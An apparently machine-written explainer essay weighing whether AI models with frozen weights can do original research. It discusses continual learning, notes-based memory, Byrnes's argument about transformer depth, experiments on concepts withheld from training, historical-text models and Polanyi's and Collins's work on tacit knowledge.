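# Will Original Thinking Still Need Human Workers While AI Cannot Learn Continually?

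## The claim and the terms it uses

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during use, without the loss of existing abilities. People learn this way throughout their working lives, but most AI models do not, because their developers stop changing the numbers inside them after release. Some writers infer that creative work and deep research will depend on people for years, since such work seems to rely on intuitions that people build up slowly and cannot write down for a machine. *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), is the best-known statement of the underlying worry (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). *Too offbeat to automate?* (Letzing, 2025) makes a related claim about the economy, that growth still relies on people for big ideas.

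A biologist in the third year of a project on antibiotic resistance may have spoiled cultures, chased a result that turned out to be contamination, and changed her mind about what the project is about. Her notebook records some of this, but the rest shows only in what she does. For example, she glances at a plate and decides to run it again, but might struggle to tell a student why.

An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it act over many steps, use tools and keep files. If an agent worked on the same project, it would start every session from the same model, plus whatever notes earlier sessions left behind. The technology news site VentureBeat quoted the AI company Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." For long scientific jobs, Anthropic recommends a progress file that serves as lab notes. The file should list failed approaches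 and why they failed, because later sessions otherwise try them again. One sample entry records in two short sentences that a numerical solver failed on a stiff set of equations and that another solver replaced it. A large part of the dispute is whether any number of sentences could convey the biologist's feel for a bad plate.

The comparison slightly overstates the biologist's advantage. The agent's model starts out trained on far more text than she will ever read. Over the three years, the developer would also replace that model several times with newly trained ones.

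### Where a model's knowledge sits

A language model is a large network of connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them step by step until the network does something useful, such as predicting the next piece of a text. Further rounds of training shape how the model behaves. The weights stay fixed after release, which is why the model is called frozen. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that praising a chatbot for a good answer does not change its weights. The article describes this as a blessing for now, because hostile users could otherwise teach the model to be racist.

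In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write a model's behaviour as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, meaning the probabilities of its possible outputs given its weights $\theta$ and its context $c$, the text it is working from. If the model's design stays the same, experience can affect later behaviour only by changing $\theta$ or $c$. When the weights are frozen, anything the agent learns while working can affect its later behaviour only through $c$.

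The context window is the most text that $c$ can hold. Anthropic's *Glossary* calls it a "working memory", as distinct from the text used in training. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, the company's flagship models take up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. An agent's searches, files and tool results fill the window much faster than conversation does. When the window is nearly full, the software has the model summarise everything so far and replaces the original with the summary, which can leave out details.

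In in-context learning, a model adapts to material in its context window while its weights stay fixed, and the adaptation can be substantial. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, a stream of 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code library or faulty queries to one database. They scored the model on each task before it had practised on that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. With records of past attempts in its context, average success rose from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates brought it to 51.6%. A frozen model can therefore improve with experience, at least where the tasks share a setting and a program can grade the answers, though neither condition is typical of a biologist's third year.

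External memory consists of notes, files or records that are stored outside the model and that software reads back into context in later sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, gives its Claude models a directory of files that they can create, read, edit and delete. Anthropic and Transformer compare this arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on notes.

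Cost is one reason not to update a model's weights every night. Another is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new material. The same weights serve many abilities, so an update that helps with a new task can disturb what the network relied on for older ones, as *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. Researchers have known about the problem since 1989 but disagree on how bad it still is. Transformer's article describes it as no less inevitable in today's large models. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), calls it "totally curable" in an interview with Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* takes a position between them and gives the best argument of the three. It argues that developers already train large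 models in several stages on very different data, which would not work if forgetting were still catastrophic. That seems right for training that a developer plans and supervises, but the argument is weaker for a model that updates itself on whatever it encounters during a working day.

A model can also forget when its weights don't change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested a method that rewrites only the model's standing instructions. Performance on financial questions rose by almost 40% while the method was tuning for them, then fell nearly to its original level after the method moved on to biology.

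One ambiguity in the word "learning" causes a good deal of talking past each other. Hou and colleagues describe how the older research took for granted that learning happens in a training stage and ends up in the weights, while newer work also counts memories and reusable skills stored outside the model. The benchmark paper *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers both in one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

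Here $s$ is whatever the agent's software stores, $e$ is new experience, and $U$ is the procedure that turns experience into changes. For a frozen model, $\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n$ and only $s$ changes. The definition at the start of this section deliberately doesn't specify where changes must be stored. If notes produce lasting improvement without harming the agent's other abilities, that is continual learning, but whether they do has to be tested experimentally.

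### Four activities inside original thinking

Original thinking means producing ideas that are new and valuable, including new questions and concepts as well as new solutions. It helps to split it up, because AI may be far along in one part and nowhere in another. In the biologist's case:

- Solving a stated problem. Her supervisor asks which of two mutations makes a strain resistant, and she finds out.
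- Choosing a problem. She decides that the mutations matter less than why resistant strains grow so slowly, and works on that.
- Inventing a concept or method. No existing measure captures the trade-off she is seeing, so she devises one, and other people start to think in terms of it.
- Judging what is worth pursuing. A pilot experiment gives an odd result, and she has to decide whether it deserves another month.

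This last kind of judgement is called research taste, the ability to tell, before the results are in, which questions and approaches are worth the time. It overlaps with choosing a problem, but researchers also use it daily in decisions too small to count as choosing a topic. It is hard to train, in people as much as in machines, because it may take months to learn whether a decision was right, and the answer may never be clear. The ability to solve stated problems is often much easier to train. Some of these problems are verifiable tasks, meaning that someone can check the result easily and reliably, as with a formal proof.

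*Continual Learning Exam* draws a similar line. It ranks agents in five tiers. An agent at the fourth tier designs its own investigation of a problem someone else supplied, and one at the fifth also picks its own problems and revises its own agenda. The paper places current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex at the first tier, where fixed rules govern what the agent retains, with signs of the second, where the agent decides for itself what to learn from. Each tier requires all the ones below it, so an agent that learns poorly cannot count as a researcher on this scale, whatever it discovers. That requirement is a design choice, so it doesn't show that research needs continual learning.

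### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the inference from frozen models to years of human work needs four premises:

1. AI systems in use do not learn continually.
2. Original work requires continual learning.
3. Nothing else can supply what is missing, because much of it is tacit: knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state.
4. The gap will last for years.

The evidence on whether deployed AI learns continually comes from product descriptions and from tests that follow an agent across a long series of tasks. If learning means only changes to a model's weights, the premise that AI cannot learn continually is mostly true. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, still treats "trained and then frozen" as the normal condition in late November 2026. He was commenting on an exception, an experiment in which Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a model a broken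 version of itself and had it repair the error by adjusting its own weights. Repairing a planted error is far less than what a person learns in three years in a laboratory, but the experiment shows that freezing the weights is a design decision. If an AI's notes also count as learning, the question becomes how much it learns, and only the tests can settle that.

Whether original work requires continual learning is partly a theoretical question about whether a model with fixed weights can form a concept that was not already within its reach. But if such a model makes a real discovery, that refutes the premise for that kind of work, whatever the answer to the theoretical question. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* favors continual learning but acknowledges that a language model may reach new insights in a field even if a mathematician can pick up a new field more efficiently.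 The distinction between the four activities matters here because a model could solve a famous stated problem without having shown that it can tell which problems are important.

The argument depends most on the premise about tacit knowledge, which is also the easiest to accept too quickly. Brookings states a strong form of it, that someone must extract tacit knowledge and put it into words before AI can learn or use it. A reader's comment at the newsletter Understanding AI gives the example that repeating a laboratory experiment should need no deep insight, but only if the original author managed to write down all the tricks that made it work. But a machine may still be able to acquire knowledge that nobody can write down, because networks learn from examples. Language models learned to follow the rules of English usage without anyone having to state them. If the record of past research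 contains enough traces of good judgement, models might learn that from training too. Studies of human expertise offer evidence on how much of a researcher's skill is tacit, and trials comparing AI and expert judgement of research ideas offer evidence on how much of it models have already learned.

Even if no agent learns on the job, its developer can train the next model on what happened there, which is another way around the premise. Hou and colleagues count this succession of revised versions as a form of continual learning. It is slower and cruder than the biologist's learning, and it misses anything the data didn't record. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects that scaling up existing systems will be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

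Informed people disagree widely about how long the gap will last. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected a satisfying solution in 2026. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August of that year, Patel still wrote of continual learning as something yet to come.

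The argument needs all four premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all four together only about 41% ($0.8^4$). The premises are probably not independent, so this figure is a rough guide. Even if a premise is false, it doesn't follow that people are about to become dispensable, because research might need them for other reasons.

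### Three senses of "necessary"

On the strongest reading of the claim, original work needs people because AI cannot do it at all. This reading is also the easiest to test, since one good counterexample is enough to refute it for a given activity.

Human workers can also be necessary in a comparative sense, meaning that AI could do the job, but worse or at a higher price. Patel grants that a model can technically rewrite his podcast transcripts, but it does not improve as it gets to know his preferences, so he says, "I still hire a human for this." In 2026 he restated his claim in comparative terms too, saying that agents limited to written notes will not do whole jobs as competently as people. Testing such a claim requires comparing people and AI on the same work, with costs included. The answer can change with every new model or price cut, and it can differ between a single task and a whole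 job.

Human workers may also be needed in the sense that AI can do the work but people must still set its aims or check its results. According to Anthropic's advice on long scientific jobs, an agent's independence depends on having some way to check its results. Where no automatic check exists, a person must do the checking. Continual learning might make that easier, but it would not obviously remove the need for someone to decide what the research is for. A laboratory whose agents learned as well as its staff might still want people to choose between a cheaper antibiotic and a safer one. The number of people needed could still fall, since one researcher might set the aims for fifty agents doing work that once needed fifty researchers.

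## Whether a model with fixed weights can form new concepts

Dwarkesh Patel made his case twice in 2025, starting with his own experience of using language models for office work. By June he had spent over a hundred hours trying to make them useful in producing his show, according to his Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He had them tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and draft essays with him a passage at a time, and he rated their work five out of ten. It bothered him that they never got better. His human editors had improved by noticing small things about him and the audience and thinking about how to use them. Patel concluded that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and get a little better with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

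A user can write instructions for a model, but Patel doubts that instructions can replace practice. In his analogy, a student tries the saxophone once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, attempts a Charlie Parker solo and also fails, so the teacher adds to the notes. No child would learn the saxophone this way, but users have no other way to teach a language model. Patel had a similar problem with Claude Code, a programming agent. It would often undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

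The saxophone example makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Playing a saxophone depends on lips and breath, which text cannot train, whereas much of research already happens in text. Patel also reports that models learn within a session. After he threw out a model's early paragraphs and showed it his own, it made good suggestions for the next one. His complaint is that the model loses this understanding when the session ends, so it cannot build on what it learned.

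Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, uses an example from laboratory work. A biologist at a dinner told him that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train for it. Patel argues that nobody will, because it doesn't pay to build one training pipeline for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, when a person would just learn both. AI companies also pay for practice environments where models rehearse using a web browser or Excel, which he thinks would make little sense if they expected models to learn such things on the job soon. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

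Nathan Lambert replied to the June essay in his newsletter, Interconnects, arguing that the problem was one of systems rather than learning. He said models adapt very quickly to the material in their context, but hardly anyone gives them the relevant material. By one estimate, everything he had published in the newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, which would have fitted into an existing model's context, but he had never tried it. He expected longer context, better retrieval and several models working together to solve the problem. He guessed that by 2027 the resulting systems would seem to adapt quickly, though they would not learn as people do.

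That answer works well for podcast transcripts but is weaker for the biologist. Lambert more or less concedes this when he names novel biological research as a case where models must learn new skills from scratch. He adds that many jobs that need continual learning don't need the most advanced intelligence.

In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, agreed that learning on the job is very useful but thought other weaknesses would limit models first. At the time, models could not match what a human programmer does in three hours, and he attributed this to their being poor agents or simply confused. He thought human and AI learning differed in degree. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning does roughly the same, but models judge their own work less reliably and need more examples to learn the same amount.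 He expected both to improve, and expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning from few examples. Models have since gone far past the three-hour mark. Greenblatt was right that much could improve without continual learning, but as those other weaknesses shrink, poor learning may become the main limit.

### Copying a learner

Lambert's reply assumes that a model can come to understand whatever software places in its context. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher interested in how brains learn, argued in March 2026 that a model cannot do this with really new ideas.

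He starts with programs that clearly learn, such as the deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games by trial and error in 2013. It has one rule for choosing the next move and another for changing its weights afterwards. It begins with random weights and no expert to copy, and its play improves the longer it runs.

Now suppose a developer trains a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a million rounds of this to predict the player's next move. It should become good at imitating the player at the stages covered in its training. The developer then freezes the weights and lets the transformer play on alone. Over the next ten million moves, the original player would keep improving and find strategies nobody had shown it. Byrnes thinks the transformer would not, even if all ten million moves fitted into its context.

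Byrnes argues that because the copy's own weights no longer change, it could keep improving as the original does only by simulating a second network. It would have to track how that network's weights change over millions of steps, using only the temporary activity that each new input sets off. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, so it would eventually find the original's learning program and run it. But a transformer can learn only what a transformer can compute, and Byrnes sees no practical prospect that this includes a complete, different learning algorithm. He argues that the only practical way to find out what a learner turns into is to run it.

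In the human version, a man called Joe studies introductory category theory for a month. A language model can imitate Joe before and after that month, because people at both stages have written plenty of text. But on Byrnes's account, it cannot imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years building a field that nobody has written about.

Commenters pointed out that current models are not pure imitators, since developers also train them by reinforcement on their own attempts. Byrnes conceded that he had not clearly distinguished the two kinds of model. One commenter suggested revising the argument to say that the limit comes from the transformer's design, however the model is trained, because the design allows only a limited number of steps in a row. That version is better, and most of the later discussion focused on it.

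Part of this question can be tested with small experiments. Since 2022, several groups have trained transformers on records of another program's learning and reported that the transformers picked up the ability to learn. Byrnes doesn't believe it, because in the results he has looked at, the transformer never clearly beats the best play in its training data. He proposes stopping the recording well before the original program has finished improving, then checking whether the transformer improves beyond that point. One participant tried a similar test with a small network that, unlike a standard transformer, carries a running memory. It copied a strategy for choosing between slot machines from 50-step examples and continued learning up to the hundredth step. However, this is a very easy problem, much simpler than playing Atari games.

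### The linear algebra thought experiment

In Byrnes's best-known illustration, a developer trains a language model on everything except linear algebra and whatever came out of it, then puts linear algebra textbooks into the context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't directly answer, or take the subject further.

The concepts of linear algebra, such as matrices, bases, rank, determinants and eigenvectors, depend on each other. A typical textbook sentence connects one of them to another, so it means nothing to a reader who understands neither. A person given the same books would also be lost on the first day. After some weeks she would understand the same sentence, because her brain had changed. Her notes would help her only because of that change. Byrnes says that if she could send them back to herself on the first day, she would be hardly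 better off, because she already had a textbook then, which is roughly the same thing.

A model with fixed weights has no such weeks of learning. A transformer handles text as a row of tokens, each of which passes up through a stack of layers. At each layer, a token can use what the layer below computed for the tokens before it. Information doesn't move back down, so whatever the model works out about a sentence at layer 60 is available to later tokens only from layer 61 upwards. An idea that depends on another idea therefore has to form at a higher layer, and the number of layers limits how long a chain of such ideas can grow in one pass. A longer textbook doesn't raise this limit, because it adds tokens but no layers.

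Byrnes describes each pass as looking at the context with fresh eyes. The software does store and reuse earlier results, so the model doesn't repeat all the work. But each layer reuses only the results stored for that layer, so the bottom layers get only lightly processed text, however many passes the model has made.

### A toy case with invented numbers

A small calculation with made-up numbers helps show where the two sides disagree. Nobody has measured anything like these numbers in a real model.

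Suppose a field has ten concepts, each of which builds on the one before and takes eight layers to form, and a model has 80 layers. In one pass over the textbook, the model forms the first concept by layer 8, the second by layer 16, and the tenth by layer 80, the last layer. No layers remain to use the tenth concept, so a question that takes eight more layers to answer can draw on at most nine concepts. An eleventh concept would need 88 layers, so the model could not form it in that pass.

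Now let the model write notes. It puts down a few sentences about the concepts it has formed, and these come back in at layer 1 like any other text. Everything then depends on how many layers the model needs to recover an old concept from its note. Call that number $r$. With $n$ concepts already on paper, the model can add another only if

$$rn + 8 \le 80.$$

The highest concept it can ever reach is then $72/r$, rounded down, plus one.

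| Layers needed to recover each earlier concept | Highest concept within reach |
|---|---|
| 8 (the note saves nothing) | 10 |
| 4 | 19 |
| 2 | 37 |
| 1 | 73 |

If the note saves no layers, as Byrnes holds, the model can write for a year and never get past the tenth concept. If it saves some, the limit is higher but still exists. The table leaves out a third case, in which a very good summary might let the model recover the entire tower in a fixed number of layers, say 16, no matter how tall the tower has become. Then 64 layers would be free for new work, enough for eight more concepts per round of notes, and depth would not limit the total number of concepts.

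Mathematicians seem to be close to that last case. Someone who works with determinants every day doesn't rebuild them from the definition, because practice has made the concept easy to recall. In a network, the equivalent of practice is a change of weights. The dispute is over whether text alone can make a concept as easy to recall for a model that has never had that practice.

### Replies and answers

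The fullest reply in the discussion first argued that a model can get past the limit on depth by generating text. The limit applies within a single pass, but a model that reasons in writing makes one pass for each token it produces, and each token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom. A model that had just grasped what a matrix is could write a plain explanation, which its early layers could then take in quickly. The stored results would in effect serve the same purpose as updated weights. The number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text, so in principle it has no limit.

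Byrnes accepts the principle but thinks it is irrelevant, because a frozen model could also imitate a general-purpose computer one symbol at a time without understanding what the computer was doing. In his view, explanations in the model's own notes would only add to those already in the textbooks, which the model couldn't use. The textbooks presumably already say, for example, that a matrix represents a linear transformation. He holds that no text could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model that was never trained on linear algebra.

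His critic replied that reinforcement learning could train a model to write for its own early layers. Such a model might find analogies that suit it, produce a dozen explanations of the same idea, detect when one isn't working and try another. This would be messy and inefficient, as the human discovery of linear algebra was. He admitted that current models are bad at this, that the training might be very expensive, and that the exchange had made him a little less confident. In the toy case, he was betting that training can push $r$ well below 8.

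The critic also argued, without disputing the theory, that much research needs few new concepts. Statistics, machine learning and computer science already have well-developed ideas, and someone who only combines them can produce plenty of useful results. Byrnes half agrees. He thinks a model can do a full day's programming without learning anything, because it has read more code than a person could in a lifetime and mostly combines what it knows, but he doesn't count that as forming concepts. In the biologist's case, this means a frozen model might well find out which mutation makes a strain resistant, but might struggle to devise a new measure that other people come to use in their thinking.

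Some of Byrnes's argument is fact: a transformer's weights stay fixed, and within a pass information never moves from later layers back to earlier ones. The rest is conjecture, including the steps the argument most depends on. Nobody has shown that understanding a field takes more sequential steps than a large model has layers, or that no text could reduce the number of steps. Byrnes offers circumstantial support, such as the billions that companies spend on training data and reports that models fall back on familiar ideas when the work gets unusual. He also cited an apparent consensus among mathematicians that AI had produced no useful new conceptual frames, but this is weaker evidence now that AI proofs have used new constructions. The other side is also guessing, because it has not shown that reinforcement learning produces the kind of notes its argument requires.

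### Experiments on concepts missing from training

A frozen model can apparently pick up a system it didn't meet in training, so the claim that understanding has to be in the weights looks false if it is read as ruling this out. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a small model of 300 million parameters (another word for weights) without any human text. Its training data came from randomly drawn programs that each emit a stream of symbols. Every sequence came from a new program, so the model had nothing to memorise and could only learn how to work out an unknown system from its output. They then froze the model and fed it Wikipedia in six languages. Guessing uniformly takes eight bits per byte of text. After a million bytes of context, the model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language.

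The same model learned from examples in its context to count, carrying digits correctly, and to identify the larger of two numbers. It also predicted which numbers are prime better than a rule based only on how common primes are at that point in the sequence (0.28 bits per symbol against 0.37). It never predicted the digits of π better than chance. Those digits also follow a definite rule, but computing them takes a long chain of arithmetic. Byrnes would expect the model to fail at that, though no person would spot the rule from the digits either.

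So a frozen model can learn a great deal that was never in its training data. But the test measured prediction, and a system can predict much Chinese text from common characters and phrases without understanding an article. Byrnes asked for a model that can criticise a field and extend it. A smaller caveat is that three quarters of this model's layers carry a running state along the text, and the standard transformer in his argument has no such state.

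Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, came closer to his example. They trained transformers on arithmetic in which the symbols stand for different things in every sequence, so a symbol's meaning comes only from the surrounding equations. The model did well even on sequences held out from training, and the *In-Context Algebra* project page describes five methods that together could solve 84.7% of those, close to the model's actual score. One method identifies the symbol that behaves like zero in addition, and another eliminates answers that the earlier equations rule out. A model with fixed weights can therefore work with symbols whose meanings it has to infer from the sequence. But only the names were new, because every sequence came from the same family of algebraic structures, which the model had plenty of time to learn during training.

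Models seem to have more trouble when they lack a concept than when they lack a name. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. They withheld every problem that used zero as a number in its own right, so the models saw the digit 0 only at the end of answers like 10. None could handle zero in the test. Two larger models, with a billion parameters each, also failed.

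Zeng and colleagues then mixed some problems involving zero into the 10,000 training examples. With 64 of these, a model that had first trained on ordinary English got over 60% of the zero problems right, and with 1,024 it passed 90%. The English text contained no arithmetic, yet models that hadn't trained on it needed about twice as many examples.

These results weakly support Byrnes, since the concept arrived only when the weights changed. I would not put much weight on them, because nobody explained zero to the models in words, and the models could not work through the problem before answering, as current systems do with arithmetic. When the experimenters held out other digits instead, nine was nearly as difficult as zero, while digits in the middle of the range were easier. That suggests the models struggle at the edges of what they have seen, which is a more ordinary failing than an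 inability to conceive of nothing. Humans were slow to develop the concept too. By the dates that Zeng and colleagues give, about 2,400 years passed between the Babylonian number system and Brahmagupta's formal definition of zero in 628.

### Models trained only on old texts

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested a larger version of the same test. He asks whether a model trained on everything up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would require training a model from scratch on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to pretend it is living in an earlier year doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially where that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly.

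Several groups now train language models only on text from before a chosen date. The best known of these models is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and photocopying. They have not reported results for any of these.

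They did test programming, which bears more directly on Byrnes's argument. The training text of a 1930 model contains nothing about digital computers. The experimenters showed the model some short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones, with a hundred tries at each problem. It solved a few, all with single lines or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions, which seems fair, but the training text surely covered codes and subtraction. Models trained on the modern web did far better. The models trained on old text improved slowly as they got larger.

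One practical problem with these models is leakage. Libraries misdate books, and later editors add introductions and footnotes, so modern facts get into the training data. Talkie, for example, had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check that uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model answers correctly about an event after its cutoff, its training data probably included later text. A model that appeared to discover relativity would need a much finer check, because a single stray paragraph could give the idea away.

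The other problem is that models trained on historical text are small and have less to learn from. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, whereas developers train modern models on tens of trillions. Because old pages often scan poorly, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions gets only 30% of the benefit it would get from clean human transcriptions for the same amount of computing. In September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* still counted Talkie, at 13 billion parameters, among the largest models of its kind. A modern model of that size would not invent anything either, so we learn little if a historical one fails to invent the helicopter.

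The GPT-1900 project adds reinforcement learning to training on old text. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, its developer trained a model on 22 billion tokens from before 1900, then rewarded it for reasoning about observations that the physics of the time could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. This version scored 0.58 on the developer's own physics evaluation, and a later one did better. The project can't settle whether a model with fixed weights can form new concepts, because reinforcement learning changes the weights. The choice of puzzles also gives the model a hint, since nobody in 1899 could have told a physicist which unexplained observations were important.

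Another approach is to hide a known discovery from a modern model. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha describes simulating two planets orbiting a star, removing the labels from the observations, and telling ChatGPT Pro that they came from a "nanocircuit" experiment with a very simple underlying rule. The model used circles, then circles upon circles, much as ancient astronomers had. It stopped after 67 minutes with a description equivalent to planets moving in circles around a sun, without reaching Kepler's ellipses. When Panchekha gave it the answer, it worked for another 41 minutes and confirmed that the answer fitted well.

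This was one trial with one model, and Panchekha wonders whether he made the problem too hard by hiding the fact that the measurements lay on a sphere. It also tests something a little different from forming a new concept, because the model already had the concept of an ellipse and even used one in its report to describe the reference star. It failed to pick the right idea from the many it had. Research taste might have helped with that, and Panchekha suspects that the model's wide knowledge of mathematics may have got in the way.

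None of these experiments settles the dispute, but Byrnes's own test could. It would take a large, capable model with one field missing from its training data, give it textbooks on that field in its context and plenty of room to write, and then ask it hard questions. Zeng and colleagues showed on a small scale that such a gap can be made, by removing numerals and mathematical symbols from a collection of web pages, which left them with 45% of the documents. Linear algebra would be much harder to remove because it is used throughout physics, statistics, engineering and computer graphics. A thorough filter would also remove a good part of modern science, while a careless one would leave the answers in the training data. A narrower and more recent field would be easier to test, but if the model passed, Byrnes could fairly say that the field wasn't deep enough.

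### A world too large for any model

Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed reach a conclusion close to Byrnes's without a premise about layers. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, they defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it or any simulator in which the agent might practise. An agent's beliefs are therefore approximations that it has to keep revising. Sutton finds the phrase "continual learning" faintly absurd because he thinks all learning is continual. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience rather than from people's. They hope to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, but they have not done so yet.

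The argument has force because a model can store only a small part of what there is to know, and which part is worth storing depends on where the model is used. The biologist needs to know how her strains behave in her incubator, a colleague down the corridor needs different facts, and both sets of facts change from month to month. A developer who fixes a model's weights before it is used in either laboratory has to guess which facts it will need.

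The premise is hard to dispute, but the argument shows only that an agent must keep updating something, which could be its notes. To conclude from the size of the world that the weights must change, one has to add a claim like Byrnes's, that notes cannot carry concepts, and nobody has tested that claim properly. The argument also applies less strongly to pure mathematics than to biology because, although there is more mathematics than any model can hold, a theorem doesn't change while someone is working on it.

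Training each new version of a model on what its copies ran into would also help it cope with a big world, but Patel expects diminishing returns. He suggests that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. If so, most of what matters in ordinary work repeats itself, and a periodic update can cover it. Such updates are least suited to original research, where the most useful thing to learn is often something that no other copy has come across.

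## What experts know but cannot put into words

A frozen model can carry experience between sessions only through notes, so it matters how much of an expert's knowledge can be written down. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, thought much of it could not be. He began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the observation that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how, and the reference site Encyclopedia.pub gives driving in traffic as another example. Polanyi thought this happens because people rely on the details while attending to the whole. A pianist who starts watching her fingers, for example, may lose her place in the piece.

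He had already given a stranger example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), where he worked out the rule that cyclists follow to stay upright. When the bicycle tips, the rider steers towards the side it is falling to. The curve has to be sharper for a bigger tilt and much gentler at a higher speed. For small tilts, the relation is

$$\kappa \approx \frac{g\,\theta}{v^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is the sharpness of the curve (one divided by its radius), $\theta$ is the tilt in radians, $v$ is the speed and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second, a tilt of three degrees calls for a curve with a radius of about 50 metres. At half that speed, the radius is about 12 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a child who memorised it would still fall off, because nobody can measure and calculate that fast. A computer can, so in this case the stated rule is useless to a person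 but perfectly good for a machine.

Polanyi also applied the idea to research. Plato's *Meno* asks how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is. Polanyi answered that a scientist who picks a good problem has a tacit sense that something is hidden there before she can say what it is. This is close to what researchers now call taste.

In 2014 the economist David Autor named this gap between knowing and telling "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Programmers have to write out every step of a task, so they can't program one that nobody can spell out. Computers replaced people in data entry, bookkeeping and much assembly-line work, where the steps are known, but had far less effect on the work of cleaners, cooks, managers and scientists. Autor's examples of tasks that people understand only tacitly range from breaking an egg on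 the edge of a bowl to developing a hypothesis about something poorly understood. An MIT paper, *tacit knowledge and future work debate*, attributes to him the view that machines could never completely substitute for this human capacity. But Autor also discussed machine learning as a way around the paradox, since a computer might infer from examples what nobody could write down, though he thought its results at the time were uneven.

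### The laser that nobody built from the papers

Polanyi and Autor argue mostly from familiar examples. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied tacit knowledge in physics laboratories, where he could check whether a skill had passed from one group to another by seeing whether the second group's laser worked.

Collins studied the TEA laser, which runs on carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. Earlier gas lasers ran at lower pressures, because in dense gas an electric current tends to jump across as a single arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem in 1968 but kept the laser secret until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying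 to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

No one Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all dealt directly with a group that had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff moves. He twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. Even after a visit, people often failed to build one and got in touch again. One group outside his sample made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

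The papers left out some details because they were secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that researchers publish enough to prove their success, but hold back what a rival would need to repeat it. The papers left out other details because the builders didn't know they mattered. One of the Canadians realised, only because of his previous experience, that another group's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. A builder of the more advanced version had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

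One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to do this found it impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that collaboration could have saved about six months and £2,000.

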